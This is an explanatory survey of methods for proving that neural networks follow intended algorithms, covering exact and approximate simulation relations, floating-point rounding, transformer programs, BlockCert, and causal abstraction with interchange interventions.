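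Some of the domains are enormous, but the networks' structure keeps the checks small. For example, there are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit card numbers, but the output of the network that tests their checksum depends only on a sum over the digits. Each digit contributes between 0 and 9, so the sum has 145 possible values, and checking them took a tenth of a second.

The shortest-path network has a proof that covers graphs of every size. Its specification is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the distance from a source to every node in rounds. After t rounds, it has for each node the length d of the shortest path that uses at most t edges. The network stores a closeness c at each node instead of a distance. It starts with c = 4,096 at the source and 0 elsewhere. In each round, a node looks at every neighbour, subtracts the length of the connecting edge from the neighbour's closeness and calls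 the best result m. It then replaces c with

ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c).

For edge lengths from 1 to 5, c is a whole number from 0 to 4,096 and m is a whole number from −5 to 4,096. A program checked that the formula returns the larger of c and m for all of the approximately 17 million pairs.

The simulation relation is c = max(0, 4,096 − d). It holds at the start, when the source has distance 0 and no other node has a path yet. If it holds in one round, it also holds in the next, because taking the larger of c and m has the same effect as taking the shorter of the old path and the best new one. After at least n − 1 rounds on a graph with n nodes, d is the true distance.

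The network's output is 4,096 − c, which equals d as long as d is at most 4,096. Beyond that distance, c stays at 0 and the network returns 4,096 for every node. The start and step conditions therefore hold on every graph, but the output condition fails when d exceeds 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that the first wrong node would be the 820th on a chain of edges of length 5, at distance 4,100, and the 4,097th on a chain of edges of length 1. The network had earlier passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, where no shortest path can be longer than 995.

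A similar proof exists for a network that searches mazes. Each cell stores a 0 or a 1 to record whether the search has reached it, and its update depends only on the cell and its four neighbours. Checking 80 local cases therefore proves the match for mazes of every size, provided the network runs for enough steps to reach the farthest cell, up to a limit of about 1.4 million steps.

To compare proofs with testing, the researchers altered single weights in their networks. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network inexact, while the exact checks found them all.

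### Why the arithmetic matters

A proof that treats a network's numbers as exact may not hold for the network that runs, because computers round. The usual format, float32, represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not the next one. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice in float32 therefore gives 16,777,216, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The result of a sum can thus depend on the order of addition, which may vary with the hardware and the software library.

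Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite several papers in which verifiers that ignore rounding give wrong guarantees. They cite one of these, *No Soundness in the Real World* by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), for the point that the order of operations in a deployed network can also make guarantees wrong.

Their own theorem gives conditions under which a layer's float32 arithmetic does no rounding. Every weight, input and constant in the layer must be an integer, or become one after scaling by a power of two, and the scaling must stay within the format's range of exponents. For each neuron, the absolute values of all the terms in its weighted sum, including the constant, must add up to at most 2²⁴ for every input in the domain. Every partial sum, in any order, is then an integer of magnitude at most 2²⁴, which float32 represents exactly. ReLU adds no error, so the same argument applies to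 the next layer.

When the condition holds in every layer, the float32 network and the exact network agree on the whole domain. Anything proved about one then holds for the other, and running the float32 network on every input counts as a proof. The shortest-path network meets the condition easily, with a largest total of 8,197. But the theorem assumes float32 or better for every operation. In the 16-bit format float16, whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are spaced two apart, so the format can't represent 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, and the network is wrong at the first node after the source.

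Some of the networks use weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary representation. For these, the researchers bound the error layer by layer instead. The Roman numeral network's output is never off by more than 0.0088, and an output that is off by less than 0.5 rounds to the right whole number. As in the argument about μ and ε, a discrete decision at the end removes a small error. Here, though, the researchers could prove the bound, because the network has a fixed number of layers and they could check all 3,999 numerals.

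Trained networks may not allow such proofs. The written networks have few active neurons, and most of their weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same shapes by gradient descent. On the card-number checksum, the trained network was about 50% accurate after more than ten million examples, no better than guessing. On Sudoku, the trained network scored 100% on every kind of test grid, but test scores don't prove it correct, and the certificate applies only to the written network.

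### Networks that turn into programs

Another approach is to train a network whose design guarantees that it can be read as a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs for this purpose in 2023. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) explain in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* that such a network keeps its intermediate results in separate named variables. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, follows a learned matching rule. It either copies a value from one matching position or adds up values from all of them. The remaining layers act as lookup tables.

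Training needs choices that can change gradually, so at first an attention unit may read a mixture of several variables. Training slowly sharpens these mixtures until each unit reads just one variable, and a converter then turns the network into Python code. Each variable in the program is a variable in the network, so the design provides the abstraction map. But training determines what the program does, so someone still has to compare the program with the intended algorithm.

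Lee and colleagues made that comparison for nine small tasks and found that the usual accuracy scores, which counted individual output symbols, were misleading. On addition, the best baseline program got 75.12% of the symbols right but only 2.73% of the complete answers. On ranking values by frequency, the figures were 82.89% and 16.45%.

A perfect score on complete answers could mislead too. One program, which had to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, made no mistakes on its test set, but a verifier found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code counted the 4s correctly, but the program could only return answers that appeared in its training data. Seven never appeared there, so it returned 6.

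The researchers then ran a similar network on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42, each containing a value that occurred six or seven times. After they added training examples with large counts and retrained five networks, all five were correct on every list. This enumeration proves the five trained networks correct in their final, discrete form, but only for lists of up to seven values.

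The same approach worked poorly for sorting. Only one of five networks passed the exhaustive check under the chosen recipe, which the researchers found after about 30 exploratory runs. On another task, the verifier needed about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours, so the researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of length eight.

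Making the choices discrete can also destroy what the network has learned. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.50% of complete answers right while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right. Even a readable program can be hard to understand. Lee and colleagues studied two frequency-ranking programs, each more than 2,000 lines long, and could explain particular errors but not the whole ranking method.

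Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, try to get shorter programs from a related design, the Discrete Transformer. Its variables are plain numbers. Attention may only fetch a number from another position, and each arithmetic unit normally takes just two inputs. After training, the researchers test whether each attention unit follows a simple pattern, such as "take the previous value", and search for a formula that fits each arithmetic unit. For a network trained to report whether two successive bits differ, the result simplifies to

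x + y − 2xy,

which is exactly right for zeros and ones. On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs scored 1.00 on test data after rounding. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillator.

These matches, however, were measured on samples rather than proved. An attention unit counts as following a pattern if it does so for a large enough share of positions in the validation data, and the formula for an arithmetic unit is fitted to sampled values. It is easy to prove that the formula x + y − 2xy is correct, but that doesn't prove that the network computes it.

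*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a method that groups the hidden states of a trained recurrent network into clusters, turns the clusters into a finite-state machine, and looks for short formulas that reproduce the machine's table. In a network that adds bit strings, for example, the hidden states formed four clusters, which the paper interprets as two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS produced Python programs with 100% accuracy on 32 of 62 tasks. Like the work on the later grid controllers, it extracts a discrete machine from continuous states, but without a proof that the machine follows a given algorithm on inputs of every length.

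Once there is a program in a suitable language, a proof can cover inputs of every length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*. C-RASP is a small language of counting and comparison rules that theorists use to describe what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts opening and closing brackets, and rejects a string if closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones or if the totals differ at the end. The researchers translate two C-RASP programs into a form that an existing model checker accepts. The checker tries to prove that the programs agree on all strings, and returns a string on which they differ if it finds one.

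An automatic search for programs used the checker and added each string the checker returned to its examples. For balanced brackets, searching from examples alone had reached 99.5% accuracy on test strings. With the checker, the search found a program provably equivalent to the specification after 21 rounds. It succeeded within the time limit on 15 of 18 languages. No checker can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

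The programs in these experiments came from the search, though, not from trained transformers. According to Jiang and colleagues, existing translations into C-RASP work only for a special class of idealised transformers. So a proof about a C-RASP program does not yet establish anything definite about a particular trained network.

### What the proofs depend on

Discrete states reduce the step condition in these proofs to a finite list of cases, such as the 50 checks for binary addition or the 80 for the maze. They also stop errors from building up, provided that each error is too small to change the next discrete choice. The shortest-path network prevents this buildup by never rounding. Its states also saturate because c can't fall below 0. This lets one finite check cover every graph, but it also makes the network fail on long distances.

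Small size matters as much. In the counting task, each additional position multiplies the number of lists by six, so checking every list, which worked for lengths up to seven, would soon become impossible. The proofs that cover inputs of any size avoid this by using an invariant, and finding one requires an idea of how the algorithm works. The researchers had such an idea from the start because every case had an expert program or an exact specification.

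An exact match is harder to prove for trained networks. The proofs for the written networks apply to the actual float32 computation, but those networks were not trained. The grid controllers were trained, but their unlimited guarantees apply only to the extracted machines unless the additional assumptions hold. The counting networks were also trained and need no such assumption, but their guarantee extends only to seven values.

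*Differentiable Exact Learning* credits Cai, Shin and Song (2017) with networks that provably perform decimal addition and several kinds of sorting, though the networks' training data also showed when the procedure should call itself and return. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention a proof by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025) for trained networks that carry out graph algorithms in discrete steps. An ordinary network makes no discrete choice after each layer that would remove the error, so a proof about it has to track the error from one layer to the next.

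## How small errors grow or die out: approximate simulation

Engineers have the same difficulty with physical systems, since a simplified model of a circuit or an aircraft never behaves exactly like the detailed one. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) extends simulation relations to such cases by requiring the distance between the two systems' outputs to stay small, instead of requiring the outputs to be equal.

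### A simulation relation with a tolerance

An approximate simulation with tolerance ε has the same start and step conditions as an exact one, but if R pairs c with a, their outputs may differ by at most ε. By the same induction as before, every run of the implementation has a matching run of the specification, on the same inputs, whose outputs stay within ε of the implementation's. An approximate bisimulation meets the step condition in both directions. Setting ε = 0 gives back the exact definitions.

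The exact relation for the parity network covered only h = 0 and h = 1. A wider relation pairs every h within 0.1 of 0 with Even and every h within 0.1 of 1 with Odd. The update |h − x| leaves the size of an error unchanged, so it takes related states to related states. The wider relation is therefore an approximate simulation with tolerance 0.1. If the network starts at 0.1 instead of 0, its output is off by 0.1 after a string of any length.

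The step condition is still as strict as before, though. If each update also adds an error of up to 0.01, h can go from 0.1 to 0.11, which the relation does not cover. Widening the relation does not help, because the same failure can occur at the new edge.

Girard and Pappas define the distance from one system to another as the smallest tolerance for which an approximate simulation exists. If the specification is deterministic, this distance equals the largest gap between the outputs of matching runs. So the existence of an approximate simulation, like that of an exact one, gives information only about behaviour.

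To find an approximate simulation, Girard and Pappas look for a function V of the two states that is at least as large as the distance between their outputs. Whenever the implementation moves, the specification must also have a matching move that does not increase V. The pairs of states with V ≤ ε then form an approximate simulation with tolerance ε. Girard and Pappas used a two-way version of this to show that a system with 100 state variables never enters an unsafe region. They widened the unsafe region by the tolerance and checked that a smaller system stays out of it. A system with 6 variables was too coarse, but one with 10 was enough, and the check took about 4 seconds instead of 51.

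### The error recursion

Let N be the network's step on some input and A the algorithm's step on the same input. To compare them, write the algorithm's values as activations, for example 0 for Even and 1 for Odd. Suppose the network is in state c, the algorithm is in state a, and the distance between them is at most e. By the triangle inequality,

|N(c) − A(a)| ≤ |N(c) − N(a)| + |N(a) − A(a)|.

The first term on the right is the old error after the network has stretched or shrunk it. If L is a Lipschitz constant for N around a, meaning that N multiplies distances there by at most L, this term is at most Le. The second term is the new error that the network makes even when it starts from the exact value. If δ bounds the new error, then

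eₜ₊₁ ≤ Leₜ + δ.

Starting without any error and applying this n times gives

eₙ ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For L below 1, the error never exceeds δ/(1 − L). For L = 1, the bound after n steps is nδ, and for L above 1, the bound grows exponentially with n.

Take a parity network with δ = 0.01, and read outputs below 0.5 as even and the rest as odd:

| L | Bound on the error after n steps | Steps with a guaranteed correct answer |
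|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 0.02 | all |
| 1 | 0.01n | 49 |
| 1.2 | 0.05(1.2ⁿ − 1) | 13 |

The update |h − x| has L = 1, so the guarantee lasts 49 steps. This bound can't be improved without knowing more about the errors. If every update comes out 0.01 too high, a string of 50 zeros takes h from 0 to 0.5, and the network wrongly outputs "odd". On a string of ones, the same network's error never exceeds 0.02, because each switch from Even to Odd turns a positive error into a negative one, which the next 0.01 partly cancels.

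In this derivation, δ only has to hold at the algorithm's values, which for parity means four cases, but L has to hold throughout the neighbourhood that the error might reach. One can also split the error by comparing both steps with A(c) instead of N(a). Then L is a property of the algorithm's step, and δ has to hold at every state the network visits.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses a bound of this second type, which holds at every point of a bounded domain. The roles are reversed in that paper, where the network is the simplified description and approximates known physical dynamics. A bound δ of this type can also restore exact simulation, because a specification that may add any disturbance of size up to δ at each step can match every move of the implementation exactly.

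### Why a network with a memory can't shrink every error

No parity network can have a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.5 everywhere. When the input bit is 0, a state near 0 has to stay near 0 and a state near 1 has to stay near 1. The two states therefore stay about 1 apart, but L = 0.5 would bring them within about 0.5 of each other. So the network can shrink errors only close to 0 and close to 1, and it must be steeper somewhere in between. The same limit applies to any algorithm that has to store information indefinitely.

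This limits what we can borrow from control theory, where many results assume incremental stability. A system is incrementally stable if runs from different starting states converge whenever they receive the same inputs. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) proves that an incrementally stable system that switches between several modes of operation has finite-state approximations of any desired precision, provided that enough time passes between switches. An incrementally stable parity network would gradually lose the count of ones it had read. In a working parity network, runs can converge only within neighbourhoods of the correct values, and the proof must also show that no run leaves those neighbourhoods.

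Some systems instead enlarge every error. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) considers a system that doubles its state, and so any error, at each step. If the state can grow without limit, no fixed tolerance works, so the paper lets the tolerance depend on the state. For states between 1 and 16, where a fixed tolerance is still possible, the varying tolerance reduces the number of abstract states from 32 to 8.

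### Rounding and saturation

Errors disappear completely where the network's step is flat, because L is then zero. Suppose the parity network passes the result of each update through

r(h) = ReLU(2h − 0.5) − ReLU(2h − 1.5).

This function is 0 for h up to 0.25, rises linearly, and is 1 from 0.75 upwards. It therefore removes any error of up to 0.25. If computing r adds a new error of up to 0.01, the next state is again within 0.01 of 0 or 1, so the error is guaranteed never to exceed 0.01 for strings of any length.

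Adding r improves the network, but the global Lipschitz constant does not reflect this. Because r has a slope of 2 in the middle, the global constant rises from 1 to 2, and the recursion then guarantees only five steps. The proof has to use the local constant instead, which the induction justifies. If the state is within 0.01 of its correct value, it lies in the flat region, so the next state will also be within 0.01 of its correct value.

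Rounding to the nearest whole number also removes any error below 0.5, provided the correct value is a whole number. It gives no guarantee for larger errors and can amplify them, so that an error of 0.6, for example, becomes an error of 1.

### Letting the bound grow

If L is 1 or more and each step adds a new error, the recursion does not give a single tolerance that holds at every step. *Bounding Errors Due to Switching Delays in Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* (Kido, Sedwards and Hasuo, 2017) relaxes the definition to handle this case, using a family of relations with one relation R(ε) for each tolerance ε. If R(ε) relates two states, their outputs must be within ε of each other, and R(g(ε)) must relate the states they reach after one step, where g is an increasing function. If there is no initial error, the bound after k steps is g applied k times to zero. Choosing g(ε) = Lε +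 δ gives the recursion above.

This form suits a feed-forward network because the bound can grow from layer to layer as long as it is small enough at the output.

Kido and colleagues apply the method to electronic switches that respond late. In one example, a voltage converter can switch every 0.5 time units, and each switch can be late by at most a thousandth of that period. Their constants correspond to L ≈ 0.993 and δ ≈ 0.0002, so the error never exceeds about 0.029. Old errors shrink by only 0.7% per step, which is enough to bound the total error over unlimited time, but the bound is more than 140 times the error of a single step.

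### Tolerances add along a chain

Developers often refine a specification in stages. For a neural network, one might show that the network refines an extracted program and that the program refines the intended algorithm. Exact refinement is transitive, so together these results prove that the network refines the algorithm, and adding more stages does not weaken the guarantee.

When approximate simulations are chained, their tolerances add. Suppose R₁ relates the network to the program with tolerance ε₁, and R₂ relates the program to the algorithm with tolerance ε₂. Pair a network state c with an algorithm state a whenever some program state b links them. The step condition still holds, because a program step matches each network step and an algorithm step matches each program step. But c's output can differ from b's by up to ε₁, and b's from a's by up to ε₂, so the combined tolerance is ε₁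 + ε₂. Girard and Pappas point out that this is a triangle inequality, not transitivity. If "approximately equivalent" means "within 0.2", the network can be approximately equivalent to the program, and the program to the algorithm, while the network and the algorithm are 0.4 apart.

Kido and colleagues chain two stages in this way, first from the converter with delays to one without, then to a finite-state model. They warn that the sum of the two stages' errors may underestimate the total if the controller reacts to measurements of the system, since the errors can then amplify each other. The same warning presumably applies to a network that reads its own earlier outputs, as language models do.

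### Comparing a network with a smaller one

Two results apply these ideas to neural networks, both with a smaller network in place of the algorithm. Prabhakar's exact method merges neurons only when their constants and their total weights from each group match. The approximate version, δ-bisimulation, allows both to differ by up to δ. (This δ limits differences between weights, whereas the δ in the recursion limits the new error in the activations.)

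For ReLU networks, the one-layer result says roughly the following. Let n be the number of neurons in the previous layer, p the number of groups into which they merge, w the largest absolute weight and M a bound on the size of the activations. An error of ε before the layer becomes at most

nwε + (pM + 1)δ

after it. This is the recursion again, with nw as the Lipschitz constant and (pM + 1)δ as the new error. The new error depends on M because a slightly wrong weight does more harm when it multiplies a large activation.

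Let a be the largest value of nw in any layer and b the largest new error. After k layers, Prabhakar bounds the total error by

b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1).

The published theorem has 2/a instead of 2a, but the recursion in its proof gives 2a. The factor of 2 appears because two neurons that are each within ε of their merged value can be up to 2ε apart. With six layers of 50 neurons and weights of up to 0.5, a is 25 and the bound is about 320 million times b. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so we don't know how much smaller the actual errors would be.

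The same paper gives a small example in which approximate merging is not transitive. With δ = 0.2, the first of three neurons can merge with the second, or the second with the third, but the three cannot all merge because the first and third differ too much. A network may therefore have no single best approximate merging, although it always has a single best exact one.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, bound the difference between two networks without multiplying Lipschitz constants. They combine the two networks into one larger network, which gives both the same input and subtracts one output from the other in a final layer. If one network has fewer layers, its values pass through the extra layers unchanged. A verifier then computes a set containing every output the merged network can produce on the input domain, and the largest value in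 that set is the bound.

This treats each network as a single step, which usually gives a much tighter tolerance than a product of worst cases. But it gives no information about intermediate values, so it could not show that a network follows an algorithm's steps.

Xiang and Shao tested the method on 27 of the networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They compressed each network from six hidden layers of 50 neurons to two hidden layers of 10. To check a safety property, they widened the unsafe region by the tolerance and ran the verifier on the compressed network. This proved 18 of the original networks safe and left 9 undecided. Checks on the originals showed that 6 of those 9 were safe and 3 were unsafe. These 6 safe networks had the largest tolerances of the 27, from 0.037 to 0.184, while the 18 that the method proved safe had tolerances of at most 0.026.

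The two-stage procedure reduced verification time by only about a fifth. Verifying all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds. Verifying the compressed networks took 13 seconds, but the 9 undecided originals took another 1,792 seconds. These times evidently exclude the calculation of the tolerance, which involves analysing a merged network that contains the original. That calculation is worthwhile only if one can reuse the tolerance for several properties.

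### BlockCert and the cost of depth

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies the layer-by-layer argument to language models with up to about three billion parameters. These models are stacks of blocks, each combining an attention layer with a small feed-forward network. For each block, BlockCert produces a surrogate to replace it and a certificate. The certificate records how much the surrogate's output differs from the original block's on a set of prompts, and includes cryptographic hashes that identify the files. Anyone with the files can repeat the computation and check the numbers.

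Andric proved a theorem in Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically, that bounds the whole model's error using the errors of its blocks. Suppose surrogate i differs from the original block by at most δᵢ on every input, and both multiply the distance between any two inputs by at most Lᵢ. Then the final outputs differ by at most the sum of the δᵢ, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks. This is the error recursion with separate constants for each block.

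The constants decide whether the theorem is useful. A transformer block adds its result to its own input, so the standard estimate of its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus that of the added part, which can't be less than 1. For 32 blocks that each add an error of 10⁻⁶, the bound on the final error is:

| L for every block | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | about 0.86 |
| 2 | about 4,300 |

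Andric lists the largest error and the Lipschitz bound for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks. On ten varied prompts totaling 251 tokens, the largest error in each block was between 0.002 and 0.041. The Lipschitz bounds were between about 1.6 × 10⁵ and 6 × 10⁵. If the other blocks have similar bounds, the error from the first block alone contributes more than 10¹⁰⁰ to the theorem's bound. The largest difference Andric measured anywhere in the model was 2.13.

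In a further experiment, Andric scaled down part of block 15, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal state by up to 42.23. This suggests that the six remaining blocks amplify errors about tenfold, or about 1.5 times per block. The estimate comes from one kind of change on a small set of prompts, so it can't replace a bound in a proof, but it does indicate that the factors above 10⁵ are probably very loose.

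The Lean proof also shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Those premises must hold for every input, but the certificates are based on errors measured on particular prompts, and even the Lipschitz bounds rely partly on values certified within a small region. Andric describes the certificates as "empirical summaries" and does not claim a guarantee for unseen inputs. A block also counts as certified if enough of its tokens, typically 94%, have small errors, so the tolerance allows some tokens to have larger ones.

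There is a more basic reason why BlockCert does not show that a model follows an intended algorithm. In all the experiments, each surrogate has the same architecture as the original block and weights copied from it, so the errors come only from numerical differences between two programs that perform the same calculation. BlockCert thus tests the bookkeeping of a refinement proof: dividing a model into steps, recording an error for each and combining the errors. A surrogate that expressed a simpler algorithm would probably have much larger errors, and the same Lipschitz constants would multiply them.

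*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that models can be trained to have small constants, but that they are less accurate. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 for the whole network predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. Like Andric's figures, this is an upper limit and may be far above the network's actual sensitivity. As with the parity network and its flat regions, a useful proof would need constants for the activations the network actually produces, which requires knowing where those activations lie.

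## Linking activations to the algorithm's variables: causal abstraction and interchange tests

Approximate simulation compares a network's activations with an algorithm's values, so it needs an abstraction map that translates between the two. A software engineer can write this map down, but for a trained network researchers have to propose one and test it. They usually change the activations that supposedly hold a variable and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if that variable changed.

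### Neurons, directions and curved coordinates

The simplest map assigns each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small network for which this fails. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether both are 1. Its hidden neurons are

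h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Only x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives a large enough sum, 1.88, so the network is always right. But each neuron mixes both inputs.

The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Rotating it back gives coordinates y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, which separate the two variables. In a larger layer, a rotation can also give a variable one or more directions of its own, even if every neuron contributes to several variables.

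Some encodings need a non-linear map. Suppose a network stores one variable as the distance of the point (h₁, h₂) from the origin and another as its angle. Converting to polar coordinates separates the two variables, which no rotation can do. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) cite growing evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly, but warn that arbitrary non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm.

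The function Abs for sorted lists only had to read a list. To test a variable in a network, researchers also have to write a new value into the activations, so they use an invertible change of coordinates. They convert the activations, replace some coordinates and convert back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a scheme in which each variable has its own group of coordinates and another group holds activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

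### Intervening and translating

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A feed-forward network fits this form, with a variable for every neuron, and so does an algorithm without loops, with a variable for every intermediate result.

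Causal abstraction relates two such models through a state map τ and an intervention map ω. The state map translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and the intervention map translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. Write N(i) for all the network's values after intervention i, and A(j) for all the algorithm's values after intervention j. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, require

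τ(N(i)) = A(ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the equation also covers ordinary runs.

The strength of this requirement depends on which interventions it covers. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found that an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues left too much freedom in choosing them. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model runs in a single fixed setting, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other. In a less extreme example, one model copies X₁ into X₂, while X₁ and X₂ are independent in the other. The models match if we may set only X₁ in the first and must set both variables to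 the same value in the second. Setting X₁ alone in the second model would reveal the difference.

Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. They use τ to translate all the low-level states compatible with a low-level intervention. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, the two interventions correspond. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no counterpart. In one of their examples, the low-level model has 99 voters and the high-level model has only the vote totals of three groups of 33. Fixing the votes of a whole group fixes its total, but fixing one person's vote does not, so the second intervention has no counterpart.

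They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. In this version, each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, and the map ignores any that are left over. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to neural networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend the theory to variables that share neurons by changing the coordinates before forming the clusters.

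Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also give an exact match for a network with hand-chosen weights. The network takes two pairs of shapes and should output true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. The intended algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two answers. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Each intervention sets one or both of the intermediate answers to the values they would have on other inputs, so each type of intervention has at most 81³ = 531,441 combinations of inputs. They supply code that verifies the match, and because the number of cases is finite, checking them all proves it for these shapes.

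### Approximate causal abstraction

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measure the distance between the equation's two sides. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if the distance is at most α for every permitted intervention and every setting of the external conditions. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition. If the external conditions have probabilities, one can instead bound the average distance, or the probability that the distance reaches some threshold.

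These measures can differ widely. Suppose the low-level model adds whole numbers, the high-level model adds only multiples of 10, and τ rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 27 + 64, adding first gives 91, which rounds to 90, while rounding first gives 20 + 60 = 80. The two results differ by 10 when the unit digits produce a carry and otherwise agree. Since 45 of the 100 pairs of unit digits produce a carry, the average distance is 4.5, the same figure Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues obtain in a similar example. The worst-case distance is 10, and the frequency of failure is 45%.

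The map τ can also amplify errors in the activations. Suppose an algorithm is an exact abstraction of an idealised network, and the real network stays within α of the idealised one. Beckers and colleagues prove that the algorithm is then an approximate abstraction of the real network with tolerance kα, where k works like a Lipschitz constant and is the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between corresponding states of the two networks. This factor can be very large if τ assigns a 0 or a 1 by comparing an activation with a threshold, because a tiny error near the threshold can flip the value.

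### Swapping a carry

To test an abstraction map, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which take the new value of a variable from another run of the same network. Consider a network that adds two-digit numbers, and an algorithm that adds the unit digits, records whether they produce a carry, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses an algorithm of this kind. With 27 + 64 as the base input and 18 + 11 as the source input, the test has four steps:

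1. Run the network on 27 + 64 and record the activations of the chosen layer.
2. Run it on 18 + 11 and record the same layer.
3. Convert both sets of activations to the map's coordinates. Replace the base run's carry coordinates with those from the source run, and convert back.
4. Continue the base run from the changed activations and read the output.

In the algorithm, 7 + 4 gives a unit digit of 1 and a carry, while 8 + 1 gives no carry. Without the carry, the tens digit of 27 + 64 is 2 + 6 = 8, so the expected output is 81. The correct sums are 27 + 64 = 91 and 18 + 11 = 29, so we would not expect a network that adds correctly to return 81 unless the swapped coordinates affect its output as the carry would.

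An interchange test can miss a wrong alignment if the source input is poorly chosen. Suppose the coordinates thought to hold the carry instead hold the tens digit of the answer. With 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, the swap would change the answer from 91 to 21, exposing the mistake, because removing the carry should give 81. But with 27 + 61 = 88 as the source, the swap would also give 81, so the mistake would go unnoticed. *MIB* reports a similar problem. In its specially chosen input pairs, which always added or removed a carry, the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer. The coordinates probably held this digit instead of the carry, and the alignment failed completely on random pairs.

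Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. If base and source are always the same input, it is ordinary accuracy. Researchers usually compute it on a sample of pairs, so the score has a margin of error.

In the two-neuron network, a wrong map can still score highly. Suppose we assign x₁ to the first neuron, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm's x₁ becomes 1, so it outputs "true". The network combines h₁ = 0.60 from the source with h₂ = 0.94 from the base, but their sum, 1.54, is too small, so it outputs "false". This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs, so the accuracy is 94%, compared with 75% for always outputting "false". In the rotated coordinates, all 16 pairs match.

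### Learning the map

Alignment methods start with a candidate algorithm and then look for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Early versions searched for each variable by testing one group of neurons after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which instead learns a rotation of the activation space.

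The user chooses a layer and the number k of directions for the variable. Let b and s be the layer's activations on the base and source inputs, and let R be the rotation. The method computes Rb and Rs, replaces the first k coordinates of Rb with those of Rs, applies the inverse rotation and runs the rest of the network. Over many pairs of inputs, it adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the difference between the network's output and the algorithm's prediction. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca, also learns k, so the user no longer has to try different values.

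Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the task of comparing two pairs of objects, and tested three algorithms that solve it perfectly. They differ in what they compute before the final answer. These are the best accuracies in the first layer:

| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Best group of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 |
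| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. The algorithms behave identically, so refinement cannot distinguish between them, but the interchange test clearly rejects the third. The first two are compatible because the second leaves out one of the first's variables. The scores for the learned rotations are the best of three searches and were computed on the same data used for the search, so they may be somewhat optimistic. In very wide layers, the search can raise the score of an untrained network.

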